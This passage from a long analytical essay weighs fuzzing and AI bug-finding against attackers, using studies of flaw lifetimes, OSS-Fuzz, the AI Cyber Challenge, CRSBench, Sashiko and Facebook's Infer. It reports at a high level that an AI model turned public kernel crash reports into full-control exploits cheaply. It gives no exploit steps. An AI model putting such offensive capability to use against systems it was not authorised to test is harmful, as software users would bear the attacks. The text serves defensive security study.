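So fuzzing used up much of the old stock of bugs it could find, while programmers kept adding new ones at much the same pace. The projects were growing, so a steady number of bugs might still mean fewer per line of code. Keller and colleagues had hoped that developers would learn from their mistakes, but the person who introduced a bug fixed it in only 46% of cases. The steady supply of new bugs matters for the models in the previous section, in which attackers eventually run short of flaws. On this evidence,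 a one-time scan can reduce the backlog, but defenders have to keep scanning new code to stay ahead.

It is harder to establish how long a bug survives before a fuzzer catches it. Ding and Le Goues estimated a median of 5 days from introduction to detection. Keller and colleagues found a median of 324 days from introduction to fix, even though developers needed only 2 days to fix a bug after it was reported.

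The difference probably comes from how each team dated a bug's introduction. Ding and Le Goues used the range of changes that OSS-Fuzz identifies automatically, which can't extend back beyond the service's records. Keller and colleagues searched the project's history for the change that produced the lines the fix later altered, which could be years older. Their method can pick the wrong change, and it worked for fewer than a fifth of the 44,102 reports they started with. The way bugs were dated may also affect another estimate, cited by Shirai and colleagues, that 77% of fuzzing bugs come from recent changes. Keller and colleagues' count puts that share at 53% at most.

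The two medians are compatible if the 5-day figure mostly describes bugs that appeared while the fuzzer was already running, and the 324-day figure includes bugs that were in the code before fuzzing began. That would be a strong argument for scanning early. Ding and Le Goues also found a median of 5.3 days from report to confirmed fix, so a project that releases twice a year would remove a typical new bug well before any user received it. Users have probably been running code with an old bug for months or years by the time a fuzzer finds it, and in an open-source project the public fix starts the patch gap. But neither team checked whether a bug's code was released before the bug was fixed, so the share that fuzzing caught before release is unknown.

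A long run of fuzzing without bug reports doesn't mean that the code is sound. Shirai and colleagues found that the encryption library mbedtls kept growing while the number of lines the fuzzer ran hardly changed. Although the project was fuzzed continuously, the fuzzer wasn't testing most of the new code.

### Public bugs that nobody has fixed

Automated bug-finding can also give attackers a list of unfixed bugs. In Ding and Le Goues's data, 22% of the published bugs had no confirmed fix, and the median unfixed bug had been open for 437 days. Since OSS-Fuzz normally publishes its reports after 90 days, anyone could read about these bugs and download an input that triggered each one.

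The figure is less alarming than it looks, because developers had left unfixed only 12% of the bugs they could reliably reproduce, compared with 86% of the others. Many of the bugs they couldn't reliably reproduce were timeouts or memory shortages, which are annoying to investigate and seldom dangerous. Developers fixed the most serious type, writes past the end of a buffer, in a median of 2.8 days.

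The one worrying exception was bugs that cause a crash so often that the fuzzer can't test the code beyond them. OSS-Fuzz found these in a median of 0.6 days, so an attacker with a fuzzer would presumably find them quickly too. Yet developers took a median of 12 days to fix them, three times as long as for comparable bugs. This group included about 13% of the bugs that let a program read past the end of a buffer, as Heartbleed did.

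The problem is more serious in operating system kernels, the core programs that control a whole machine. Google runs its kernel fuzzer, syzkaller, continuously in a service called syzbot, which publishes its reports, including those for unfixed bugs. Ding and Le Goues cite a study of 2,269 syzbot bugs in which the median time to a fix was 38 days for Linux and under 20 days for three related systems. The Linux median is several times that of the typical OSS-Fuzz project.

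A public crash report used to be of limited use to anyone who lacked the skill to build an exploit from it. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview some Linux flaws that syzkaller and syzbot had found in 2024 and developers had since fixed. The model turned them into exploits that took full control of a machine. One exploit took half a day to build and cost less than $1,000. The fuzzer had classified the underlying flaw as an improper read of memory, but the flaw also let an attacker change memory, which is usually worse. A developer who prioritized fixes by that label would have underestimated the flaw.

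### What attackers have done with fuzzers

There is much less evidence about attackers' fuzzing than about defenders'. Carlini and colleagues say that fuzzers did help attackers find flaws faster, but they give no figures. By 2012, hackers found flaws in software products mainly by random fuzzing and by inspecting binaries, though "hackers" here includes researchers who report what they find. Attackers have no reason to reveal how they found a flaw, and it usually can't be inferred from the flaw itself. The animated cursor flaw, for example, was exploited in the wild, but that doesn't show that an attacker found it by fuzzing.

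This makes it hard to prove that fuzzing has helped defenders more. Tens of thousands of fixed bugs show that defenders use it heavily, but many of those bugs might never have led to an attack. To check how relevant the bugs were, Keller and colleagues compared 18,794 OSS-Fuzz bugs with CVEs in the same projects. Only 9.2% of the bugs were of the same type as one of their project's CVEs, and they concluded that fuzzing is more of a niche tool than people might expect. But fuzzing may also remove some types of flaw so early that they rarely become CVEs. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and it matched general types of mistake, not individual flaws.

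There are still good reasons to think defenders gained more from fuzzing than attackers did. They can fuzz code before anyone else has a released copy, and for open-source projects Google pays for the machines. An attacker who runs the same fuzzer afterward also needs exponentially more computing power to find what is left. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favor defenders in the long run partly because of the same timing advantage, since defenders will use models "to fix bugs before new code ever ships".

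### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The history of fuzzing is not very reassuring about the transition to AI bug-finding. Miller's group published its tool in 1990, fuzzing became prominent around 2006, and OSS-Fuzz started in 2016. Adoption was slow for much of that time because companies didn't bother to run a free program on their own code. Attackers may have been slow to take up fuzzing too, which would have made the delay less harmful. Neither side is likely to take that long to adopt AI, so defenders who wait could be harmed much sooner.

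AI also finds flaws in software that years of fuzzing have made a harder target for other fuzzers. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where data enters the code. It ranks the worst crash from each attempt on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of the program. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, produced one crash at level 3 and none above it. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and level 5 control of ten fully patched programs.

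One flaw that Mythos Preview found was in FFmpeg, a video library that many researchers have fuzzed. A programmer made the underlying mistake in 2003, and it became a vulnerability in 2010, when someone reorganized the code around it. Fuzzers and human reviewers missed it for the next 16 years, because the program failed only on a video frame so unusual that random changes would be very unlikely to produce it. Google's Chrome team described the same problem, in which a later edit makes old code dangerous. Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to exploit. But defenders missed it for so long in a heavily tested library that a company can't assume years of fuzzing have found every flaw in its own code that an AI model might find.

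Much other code has never been fuzzed. Setting up a fuzzer takes expertise, and OSS-Fuzz accepts only projects that are widely used or critical. Even when a project is fuzzed, a badly designed fuzz target can keep the fuzzer from reaching large parts of the program. Shirai and colleagues cite a study in which fuzz target design accounted for 61.7% of the obstacles that kept fuzzers from reaching more code. AI agents can write fuzz targets or work without them. Anthropic gave its agents little more than the program and a paragraph asking them to find a vulnerability. Such agents could bring serious testing to small projects that never had it, but they also make those projects easier for attackers to search. The developers of these projects may also be the least able to deal with many bug reports at once.

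Fuzzers also tend to miss flaws that don't cause a crash. The CVEs in the projects Keller and colleagues studied included such flaws in access control, password handling and cryptography. An AI model can look for them by comparing what the code does with what it should do, but someone then has to decide whether the model is right. Carlini and colleagues focused mainly on memory errors, partly because existing tools can confirm them automatically. All 112 bugs that an earlier Claude model reported in Firefox were real. Defenders can't count on that accuracy for flaws that no tool can confirm, so developers may not fix them as quickly as they fixed OSS-Fuzz bugs.

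The most important difference from fuzzing is that AI can both find flaws and write exploits for them. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say their main concern about Mythos Preview was its ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one. In a test on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had already fixed, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

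This new ability changes little for unreleased code, and can even help defenders decide which bugs to fix first. In released software, it removes a delay that used to protect users. Developers could once publish a fuzzer's crash report or a fix knowing that most readers couldn't turn it into an attack, but many more readers can with a model like Mythos Preview.

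## How long flaws survive in code, and how many are new

Checking each code change when programmers submit it can catch only the flaws introduced by that change. Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg that had been exploitable for 16 years, so even a perfect check introduced in 2025 would have missed it. The benefit to defenders of scanning before release therefore depends on how many flaws are new and how many are already in old code.

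### Working out when a flaw entered the code

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied the 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. They searched older versions of the code by hand to find when each flaw first appeared, and chose the earliest possible date when in doubt. Of the 140 flaws, 87 (62%) were already there when the study period started, so a perfect check on every change from that day on would have missed all of them. Even in the last year and a half of the period, 11 of the 21 flaws that developers fixed were from before it started.

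The old code had about as many flaws per line as the rest, since it made up 61% of the final version and a similar share of the flaws. It was also improving, since reports of old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later studied 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox. They found that both became more secure, but that today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

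Tracing thousands of flaws to their origins by hand is too slow, so Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated when each flaw was introduced from the program's change history. For each fix, they took a weighted average of the dates when the altered lines and some nearby lines had last changed before the fix. They tested the method on 1,171 flaws with known origins. It overestimated the average age by 117 days, and single estimates were often wrong by years, so only averages over many flaws are reliable.

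Across 11 open-source projects, the average flaw had been in the code for 4.1 years (1,501 days) when developers fixed it. The average was 2.1 years in Chromium, 7.1 in OpenSSL and 8.7 in the network tool tcpdump. Developers fixed only a tenth of the flaws within 188 days. In a project that releases every six months, about 90% of flaws with such lifetimes would reach users. That figure is too high for flaws in general, because the data cover only flaws with CVEs, and a flaw that developers catch before release seldom gets one.

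The most careful record of how long flaws survive in a single program is probably curl's. curl transfers data over networks and runs on more than 30 billion devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, searches the code's history for the exact change that introduced each confirmed flaw. *A twenty-five years old curl bug* (2024) puts the median age of 161 flaws at just over seven years. *More views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the median had fallen to about six years by July 2025, but cautions that the drop may be temporary. In 2026 Stenberg announced the longest-lived curl flaw yet found, which had been in the code for 24.97 years.

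Two studies give very different estimates of how long flaws survive in the Linux kernel. Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, examined 6,464 CVEs and found a median of 5.4 years from introduction to fix. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, examined 125,183 bugs and found a median of 0.7 years.

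Qu counted bugs of every kind, including those that developers caught soon after making them, and only 158 had a CVE on record. Qu found that 60% of the bugs kernel developers fixed in 2024 and 2025 dated from the previous two years, and 6.5% were more than ten years old. Przymus and colleagues looked only at long-maintained kernel versions and counted a flaw once for each version it affected. This raises the median, since an old flaw usually affects more versions than a new one. In the newest of those versions, the median was 3.0 years. So kernel developers seem to catch most ordinary bugs fairly early, while the security flaws they fix in long-maintained versions are usually several years old.

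### The flaws that nobody has found

These ages describe only flaws that somebody has found. A flaw that is still hidden has no recorded lifetime, and it may be older than any in the data. Statisticians call this right-censoring, and it makes recent code look better than it is. In Qu's data, bugs from 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average and bugs from 2022 lasted 0.8 years, but Qu collected the data in January 2026, when no bug from 2022 could have been much more than four years old.

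Qu considers it fairer to compare the share of bugs found within a year, which rose from 0% of those introduced in 2010 to 69% of those introduced in 2022. Even that comparison is doubtful because, according to Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025), developers began in 2013 to record which change had introduced each bug. A bug introduced in 2010 and fixed within a year would therefore be missing from the data, which may explain the 0%.

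Shape of Code also points out that many other mistakes disappear without a report because developers delete or rewrite the code for unrelated reasons. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of the flaws developers fixed rose by about 43 days each year. The rise is hard to interpret, but they thought the more likely explanation was that programmers were adding flaws at least as fast as they fixed them. If developers had been catching up on a backlog while adding few new flaws, the mix of ages should have shifted toward old flaws, but the distribution kept the same shape and stretched. Alexopoulos and colleagues also saw no noticeable change in the lifetimes of the kernel's memory flaws after modern fuzzers arrived, partly because new fuzzing methods kept finding very old ones.

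AI may be having a similar effect. In *SoK*, a review of AI systems that find and fix flaws, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) also examined public vulnerability records. From July to October 2026, people reported serious flaws at least ten years old at 6 to 11 times the 2025 monthly rate. Most of that increase followed the surge in disclosures of all kinds, but the share of old flaws also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. Lbath and colleagues saw no sign that the old flaws were running out.

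These records are weak evidence about AI itself. Fewer than 3% of the year's CVE records list an AI system as the finder, and outside the kernel only 2% to 3% of records have a known flaw age. Outsiders can't see when a flaw entered a closed-source product's code, so *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses the number of affected releases as a substitute for its age. Individual cases are consistent with the totals, though. In June 2026 curl fixed 18 flaws in one release, including one that was 25 years old. Paganini (2026) credits the AI security firm AISLE with six of the 18 in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*. In the kernel, AI tools have often found flaws in old or obscure driver code, many of them low priority, according to Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026).

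### New code is riskier line for line

An analysis of Android by Google (2024) seems to point the other way, since it concludes that the problem lies overwhelmingly in new code. The argument starts from the lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured. These closely follow an exponential distribution, which means that developers remove about the same fraction of the remaining flaws each year. If the average lifetime is λ years, the share of a batch of flaws still in the code after t years is

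e^(−t/λ)

With λ at 4.1 years, 30% of flaws remain after five years, so new code has 3.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. With the shorter lifetimes that Google observed in Android and Chromium, new code has 7.4 times as many.

This is compatible with the OpenBSD result because, although each old line is less likely to contain a flaw, a large program can have far more old lines than new ones. The exponential curve allows for many old flaws, since half of those that developers fixed were more than about three years old. The calculation also assumes that undiscovered flaws will disappear at the same rate as those already found. If some are much harder to find, old code is less safe than the formula implies.

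### How long it would take to halve the flaws in use

The same figures give a rough idea of what perfect pre-release scanning could achieve by itself. Suppose that from today a company catches every new flaw before release but doesn't use the new tool on its old code, where it keeps finding and fixing flaws at the usual pace. With the average lifetime of 1,501 days, half of today's flaws would remain after 2.9 years, about 30% after five years and 9% after ten. Halving would take 1.4 years with Chromium's average lifetime and 4.9 years with OpenSSL's.

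If people stopped looking for flaws in the old code, those flaws would disappear only when programmers happened to replace the lines containing them. That could take a long time, since code from before the study still made up 61% of OpenBSD after 7.5 years. The figure doesn't show how many of the original lines were gone, though, because the old code's share also falls when programmers add new code.

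No real scan catches everything. If the number of flaws was steady beforehand, and the scan lets through a fraction r of the former flow of new flaws, the number after t days, as a share of today's, is

r + (1 − r) × e^(−t/1501)

| New flaws | Old flaws | Time to halve the total |
|---|---|---|
| Scan catches all | Developers fix them twice as fast as before | 1.4 years |
| Scan catches all | Usual pace | 2.9 years |
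| Scan catches 80% | Usual pace | 4.0 years |
| Programmers add twice as many, scan catches 80% | Usual pace | 7.4 years |
| Scan catches 50% | Usual pace | Never quite |
| Scan catches all | Nobody looks for them | Depends on how fast programmers replace old code |

These times are for the code itself, and users would still have to install each fix. The estimates are also too short for a program that gains more new flaws each year than the last, because more of the flaws that developers fix are then young, which lowers the average age. If the flow of new flaws had been doubling every six years, as Google assumes code does in its simulation, the same measured ages would imply a halving time of about 5.4 years instead of 2.9.

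Catching 80% of new flaws by checking single changes may be difficult. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* found that introducing a flaw takes at least four changes on average, so the last one may look harmless by itself. The changes that introduced kernel flaws also tended to be large. Half added at least 56 lines, while half of the fixes added four or fewer. Przymus and colleagues inspected 23 of the large changes and found that most were competent, well-reviewed work, and that nearly all either added a whole feature, such as a new driver, or reorganized existing code.

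It is unclear whether AI-written code adds flaws faster. None of these lifetime studies separates it from human-written code. The AI-written utilities that Miller's group fuzzed did well, but they were an easy case. Even if AI writes code of the same quality, programmers who use it to produce twice as much will add twice as many flaws. *More views on curl vulnerabilities* notes that the exact effect of a change in how people write code today won't be visible for many years.

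### Removing whole classes of flaw

Defenders can also make some flaws impossible to write. In C and C++, the languages of most older system software, the programmer has to remember the length check that was missing from the photo viewer. A memory-safe language such as Rust does the check automatically. If a programmer made the same mistake in ordinary Rust code, a file with a false length would at worst stop the program, without letting an attacker write past the end of the memory.

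Android's developers began moving new work to memory-safe languages around 2019 and changed most of the old code only to fix bugs. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android's memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. Their share of all Android flaws fell from 76% to 24% over the same period, although most of the code was still in unsafe languages. That share fell below 20% in 2025.

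This is the closest real test of the halving example. If new memory flaws had stopped completely in 2019, between 70% and 86% of the old ones would have been gone within five years, depending on which average lifetime applies. Reports actually fell by at least 78%. Because the switch was gradual, something else must have helped, and Google suggests it was the company's parallel work on the older code.

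*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) estimates 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines of Android's Rust, compared with about 1,000 per million lines of its C and C++. The Rust figure comes from a single flaw in about five million lines. Google fixed that flaw before any public release. It was in "unsafe" Rust, the roughly 4% of the code where programmers switch off some of the language's protections. The Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws. But even if they eventually find a hundred times as many, the Rust code would have about a fiftieth of the flaw density of the C and C++ code.

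Memory-safe languages don't prevent mistakes in a program's logic. The 25-year-old curl flaw of 2024 was such a mistake, and Stenberg says that Rust would not have prevented it. OSnews' *A twenty five year old curl bug* attributes about 40% of curl's flaws, and about half of its most serious ones, to the use of a language that isn't memory-safe. Rewriting curl in Rust would leave the other flaws and could introduce new logic errors.

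Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers. Such proofs used to take years of expert work, including 20 person-years for the seL4 operating system kernel. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* explains that Claude wrote the proofs, in some cases after patching bugs it had found, and that a computer can check them.

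A proof that certain inputs cannot cause a memory error remains valid when better models appear, so no attacker's model will find such an error among those inputs. This makes proofs valuable for old code, which defenders relying on scans would have to search again with each new model.

But the proofs cover only part of each library. Lbath and colleagues count 239 entry points (places where other programs call a library), or about two per library. The proofs rule out crashes only for inputs up to a set size, and some programs fail only on very large inputs, as Miller's group found in 2020. Some proofs apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, so they don't cover errors that depend on the timing of simultaneous tasks. Those errors are among the hardest to find. Qu found that they lasted 5.1 years on average in the kernel, the longest of any type. Ruling out crashes also doesn't rule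 out other flaws, such as accepting a wrong password. When developers change the code, they need a new proof.

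## Controlled tests of AI on code changes and on whole programs

Checking every code change before release helps only if the check catches most of the new flaws. To measure how many an AI system catches, researchers can give it code whose flaws they already know. Some tests use a single change and others use a whole program, so comparing them also gives some idea of which is easier to search.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

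The largest test of this kind was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Teams built systems that had to find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

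The final had two main kinds of task. In a delta scan, the system received a program and a change to it, as if a developer had just merged the change, and had to find flaws that the change introduced. Flaws in the older code earned no points, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper. In a full scan, the system searched an entire program, as a company might when it prepares a new version. The delta scans had 30 planted flaws and the full scans had 33, according to *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the final conducted with its organizers.

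A system proved a flaw by submitting an input that triggered it, and a fix earned more points than a proof. The organizers supplied fuzz targets for both code-change and full-scan tasks, and only flaws reachable through those targets counted. The targets gave the systems some help even in full scans, because someone searching an ordinary program first has to work out where an attacker's data could enter it.

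Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and fixed 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Many reports give 77% and 61% instead, because DARPA originally counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number. At the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% and fixed 25%. No single system came close to finding all 54. Several systems broke down, including those of the second- and third-placed teams, which stopped working partway through, so the results depend partly on how reliable the systems were.

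DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney explains that a task is one successful submission, such as a proof of concept or a fix. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which at that rate would imply about 2,400 successes, but Zhang and colleagues count fewer than 600 submissions after removing duplicates. Finding and fixing a flaw therefore cost much more than $152. Team Atlanta, the winner, spent about $103,000 and submitted 43 correct proofs of concept, or roughly $2,400 each, though that money also paid for its fixes.

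### How realistic the planted flaws were

Experts made most of the planted flaws by hand, basing them on past flaws, so that the AI couldn't recall the answers from its training data. Daniel Stenberg examined the flaws the organizers had added to curl and, in *AIxCC curl details* (2025), called them "actual and perhaps even realistic". Some of the planted flaws weren't very realistic. Zhang and colleagues mention three backdoors, including one in curl, that were labeled with the word "flag" and that a programmer could fix by deleting.

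An ordinary fuzzer with 16 processor cores per fuzz target found 34 of the 63 flaws within six hours. The organizers had deliberately made some flaws easy for fuzzers to find, to test how well the systems fixed them. But the programs came from OSS-Fuzz, and natural flaws that remain in them have often survived years of fuzzing. The 86% success rate is therefore probably too high an estimate for the flaws that remain in well-tested software.

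The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects. The teams fixed 12 of those 25. These finds are better evidence than planted flaws that the systems work on real ones, but a success rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many real flaws the programs contained. The maintainers of one program had independently found and fixed one of the 18, which is a small example of rediscovery.

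### Whether a single change is easier to search

The AI systems seem to have had a greater advantage over fuzzing in delta scans than in full scans. They found 22 flaws that the ordinary fuzzer missed, 15 in delta scans and seven in full scans. Zhang and colleagues explain that a language model can read a code change, work out what input would reach the new code, and write that input. In some cases, the input had to follow a complicated format or pass through a text conversion that a fuzzer's random changes would almost never get right.

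The 15-to-7 split isn't a fair comparison of the two tasks. Several of the full scans covered programs with flaws made deliberately easy for fuzzers to find, which left fewer for the AI systems to find alone. The delta scans were also unlike everyday code review. The changes with planted flaws ranged from 163 to 1,407 lines, while those without any ranged from 3,200 lines to over a million. The final therefore provides little evidence of how the systems would handle the small, harmless changes that make up much of a reviewer's work.

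Newer models have since repeated some of these tasks. CRSBench, a 2026 test suite from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), combines planted flaws with real ones from the past. According to OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results*, three AI agents tried to fix 304 flaws, with three attempts at each. The agents had the whole program for every flaw, and for some they also had the change that introduced it.

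| Agent's model | Fixed, with the change supplied | Fixed, with only the whole program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9% | 84.0% |

*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) describes the change in such tasks as an explicit signal of where the fault lies. Here the signal changed the results by at most about six percentage points, and part of that may be because the two groups contained different flaws. So a capable agent can usually navigate a whole program when it has to fix a flaw. Finding an unknown flaw is harder because the agent hasn't been told that one exists.

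The fix rates depend on what counts as a fix. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code, a coding agent running an early-2025 model, fix flaws from the final. Experts read the 53 fixes that passed every automatic test and found that 20 were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. To catch more wrong fixes, CRSBench tests them with several different inputs that trigger the flaw. A fix that misses the cause leaves the flaw in the code, and if the program has already been released, the fix can also show attackers where to look.

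### What Sashiko caught that people had missed

Sashiko, an AI system that reviews proposed changes to the Linux kernel, has been tested in conditions much closer to ordinary review. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) announced the system in March 2026. It ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and reviewed every change sent to the kernel's main mailing list. Sashiko examines each change in several stages, with separate checks for matters such as memory, timing and security, and tries to disprove its findings before reporting them.

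Sashiko's developers took the latest 1,000 kernel fixes that name the change that introduced the bug, and tested whether Sashiko could find the bugs by reviewing those original changes. It found 53.6% of them. The project's testing tool uses an AI judge to compare Sashiko's comments with a description of each known bug, so the scoring depends partly on that judge's accuracy.

The developers chose only bugs that human reviewers had missed, so the human score on this test is necessarily zero. Sashiko's documentation suggests that the system is therefore "in some sense" already above the human level, but the test leaves out every bug that reviewers did catch, and Sashiko might have missed many of those. The result is better evidence for adding an AI reviewer than for replacing the human ones, because Sashiko caught about half of the bugs they had missed.

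If Sashiko caught 53.6% of the security flaws that now get past human review, and developers fixed all of those before release, the number of flaws in the code would take about 11 years to halve under the previous section's formula. With a check that caught 80%, it would take four years. But the 53.6% comes from a test on bugs of every kind, and Sashiko's success rate for security flaws alone could be higher or lower.

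*What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) notes that Sashiko instructs its model to read the code around a change, so it may report an old bug to a programmer who only edited something nearby. That could annoy the programmer, but reviewing changes this way can also uncover some old flaws that a check of only the new code would miss.

### False alarms

Sashiko's developers estimate from a limited number of manual checks that its false alarm rate is "well within 20% range", with most of the false alarms in a gray zone. But Stoakes (2026), a kernel maintainer replying to the announcement, judged about half of the comments on one set of his own changes to be noise, though the other half helped him fix several bugs. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 16 of 48 review threads were wrong.

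These figures come from small samples and count different things, so the actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from under a fifth to about a half. The developers can also lower the rate by making the system more cautious about reporting bugs. Gushchin said that some early instructions for AI kernel review leaned heavily toward avoiding false alarms, which made the reviews miss real bugs. A figure for bugs found therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same setting.

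Measuring false alarms properly would require a set of changes known to contain no bugs. Gushchin asked for one, but Stoakes doubted that perfect changes existed in the kernel. Without such a set, it is unclear whether a comment that nobody can confirm is a false alarm or describes a real bug that is hard to trigger.

The AI Cyber Challenge avoided this problem by planting false reports along with true ones. The systems received 13 warnings in the style of a static analysis tool, five of them false. Two systems that relied mainly on a language model's judgment assessed ten and nine of the 13 correctly. Team Atlanta's system accepted a warning only if it matched a proof of concept, but it wrongly matched two of the false warnings.

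A proof of concept can settle many doubtful cases. Wu and colleagues built a system that tries to write one for each of Sashiko's reports. It succeeded for 49 out of 100, compared with 10 for an earlier AI tool and 9 for a fuzzer. Maintainers were also far more likely to confirm reports that came with a proof of concept. The other 51 reports aren't necessarily false alarms, because a proof of concept for the kernel can require a particular configuration or simulated hardware.

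### Searching a whole program

CyberGym, a widely used test of AI on real flaws, also gives the agent a whole program. In its standard setting, the agent reads a description of a known flaw and has to write an input that triggers it. The description makes the search much easier, so a high score doesn't show that the agent would have found the flaw without it. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, June 2026) extended the approach to the whole process from discovering a flaw to fixing it, with 920 real flaws in 139 projects.

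CRSBench is closer to an open search. Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer a leading model, had only basic instructions and up to eight hours per attempt. It found 244 of the 304 flaws (80%) at least once in three attempts, while a fuzzer found 80 flaws. Each attempt cost about $17 in model fees. The same agent found 47 of 51 flaws selected from the AI Cyber Challenge final, a higher proportion than all seven teams' systems together found in the full set in 2025.

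Some of that improvement may come from memorized answers. DARPA had promised to publish the final's tasks, and the real flaws in CRSBench were already public, so a model could have seen some of the answers in training. An agent with internet access could also look them up. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) blocked such searches when testing its agent on CyberGym, but this does not remove what a model has already learned.

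Agents did worse on other 2026 tests. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) gives credit for any distinct crash an agent can cause, and in 13 of its tasks none of the three models tested could trigger the confirmed flaws. *VulnGym* (2026) requires agents to explore complete codebases and trace how each flaw arises, and found that they were still limited at both. Success on a whole program seems to depend heavily on whether the agent is told where to start and whether a crash can confirm its answer.

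A code change gives an agent a place to start looking for bugs, but the agent may still need the rest of the program. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting Vulnerability-Inducing Commits via Multi-Stage Reasoning with LLM-Based Agents* that judging a change means combining the edited lines with the programmer's description and the surrounding code. *DREA* (2026) found that agents detected more when they could form a suspicion and explore the codebase to test it than when they received a fixed selection of code. The best time to scan may therefore be when a change arrives, with the whole program available to the agent.

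### If an attacker runs the same search

None of these tests includes an attacker searching the same code. CRSBench ran the same agent several times, though, which gives some hints about how such a contest might go. An average attempt by Opus 4.6 found 63% of the flaws, while three attempts together found 80%. So if a defender scanned once before release and fixed everything the agent found, an attacker who ran the same agent twice more could expect to find about 17 of every 100 flaws originally in the program. A defender can reduce that number cheaply by scanning several times before release.

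The overlap between different tools is more encouraging for defenders. The agent found 74 of the fuzzer's 80 flaws, or 93%, compared with about 80% if the two searches had been independent. Flaws that are easy for one tool to find tend to be easy for another, so a defender who scans first removes more of what an attacker would find than the independent-search model predicts. But running the agent and the fuzzer together uncovered 12 of the 54 flaws that both had missed separately, so an attacker who combines tools in a new way may still find flaws after a thorough scan.

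The delta scans also gave every system the code change. If the source code is private, only the developers have that clue, but in an open-source project attackers have it too.

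## Workplace evidence on checking code before release

Finding a flaw before release helps users only if a programmer then fixes it. That programmer, who has other work to do, must read the warning, believe it and change the code. The clearest evidence that the timing of a warning affects whether this happens comes from Facebook and Google. Before language models could review code, both companies spent years trying to get their programmers to use static analysis.

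### Facebook's Infer

In 2013 Facebook bought the startup behind Infer, a static analysis tool that follows data through many parts of a program and warns of errors such as likely crashes. At first Facebook ran Infer every night on the code of its Android app. The Infer team chose 20 to 30 bugs from the resulting list and assigned them to the programmers who seemed best able to fix them. The programmers fixed almost none, although the team thought that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false.

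The team then set Infer to check each change when a programmer submitted it for review and to post its warnings alongside the human reviewers' comments. Programmers fixed more than 70% of the bugs it reported this way, even though the analysis and its false-alarm rate had not changed.

Facebook's programmers explained that someone whose change is under review is already thinking about that code, while someone who gets a warning weeks later has to drop other work and remember what the code was meant to do. The right person to fix an old bug can also be hard to find, since whoever wrote the code may have left the company. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) adds that warnings about merged code usually become tasks, and that one engineer can easily have hundreds waiting. An important warning can get lost among trivial ones.

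This wasn't a controlled experiment. The first attempt involved only a few dozen bugs that were already in the code, while the warnings at review normally covered only new bugs. An old bug that has never caused a problem may deserve less attention, so part of the difference could come from the kind of bugs reported.

Facebook also had more success with old code when security specialists read the results. Its Zoncolan tool looked for security and privacy flaws in the website's more than 100 million lines of code. It checked every change and regularly scanned the whole codebase. Security engineers read the results of the full scans and passed the important findings to the responsible teams. In six months, Facebook caught 211 severe flaws at review and 122 in merged code. Only about a third of Zoncolan's types of check ran at review, because Facebook tested each type extensively before showing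 its warnings there.

### Google's three failed attempts

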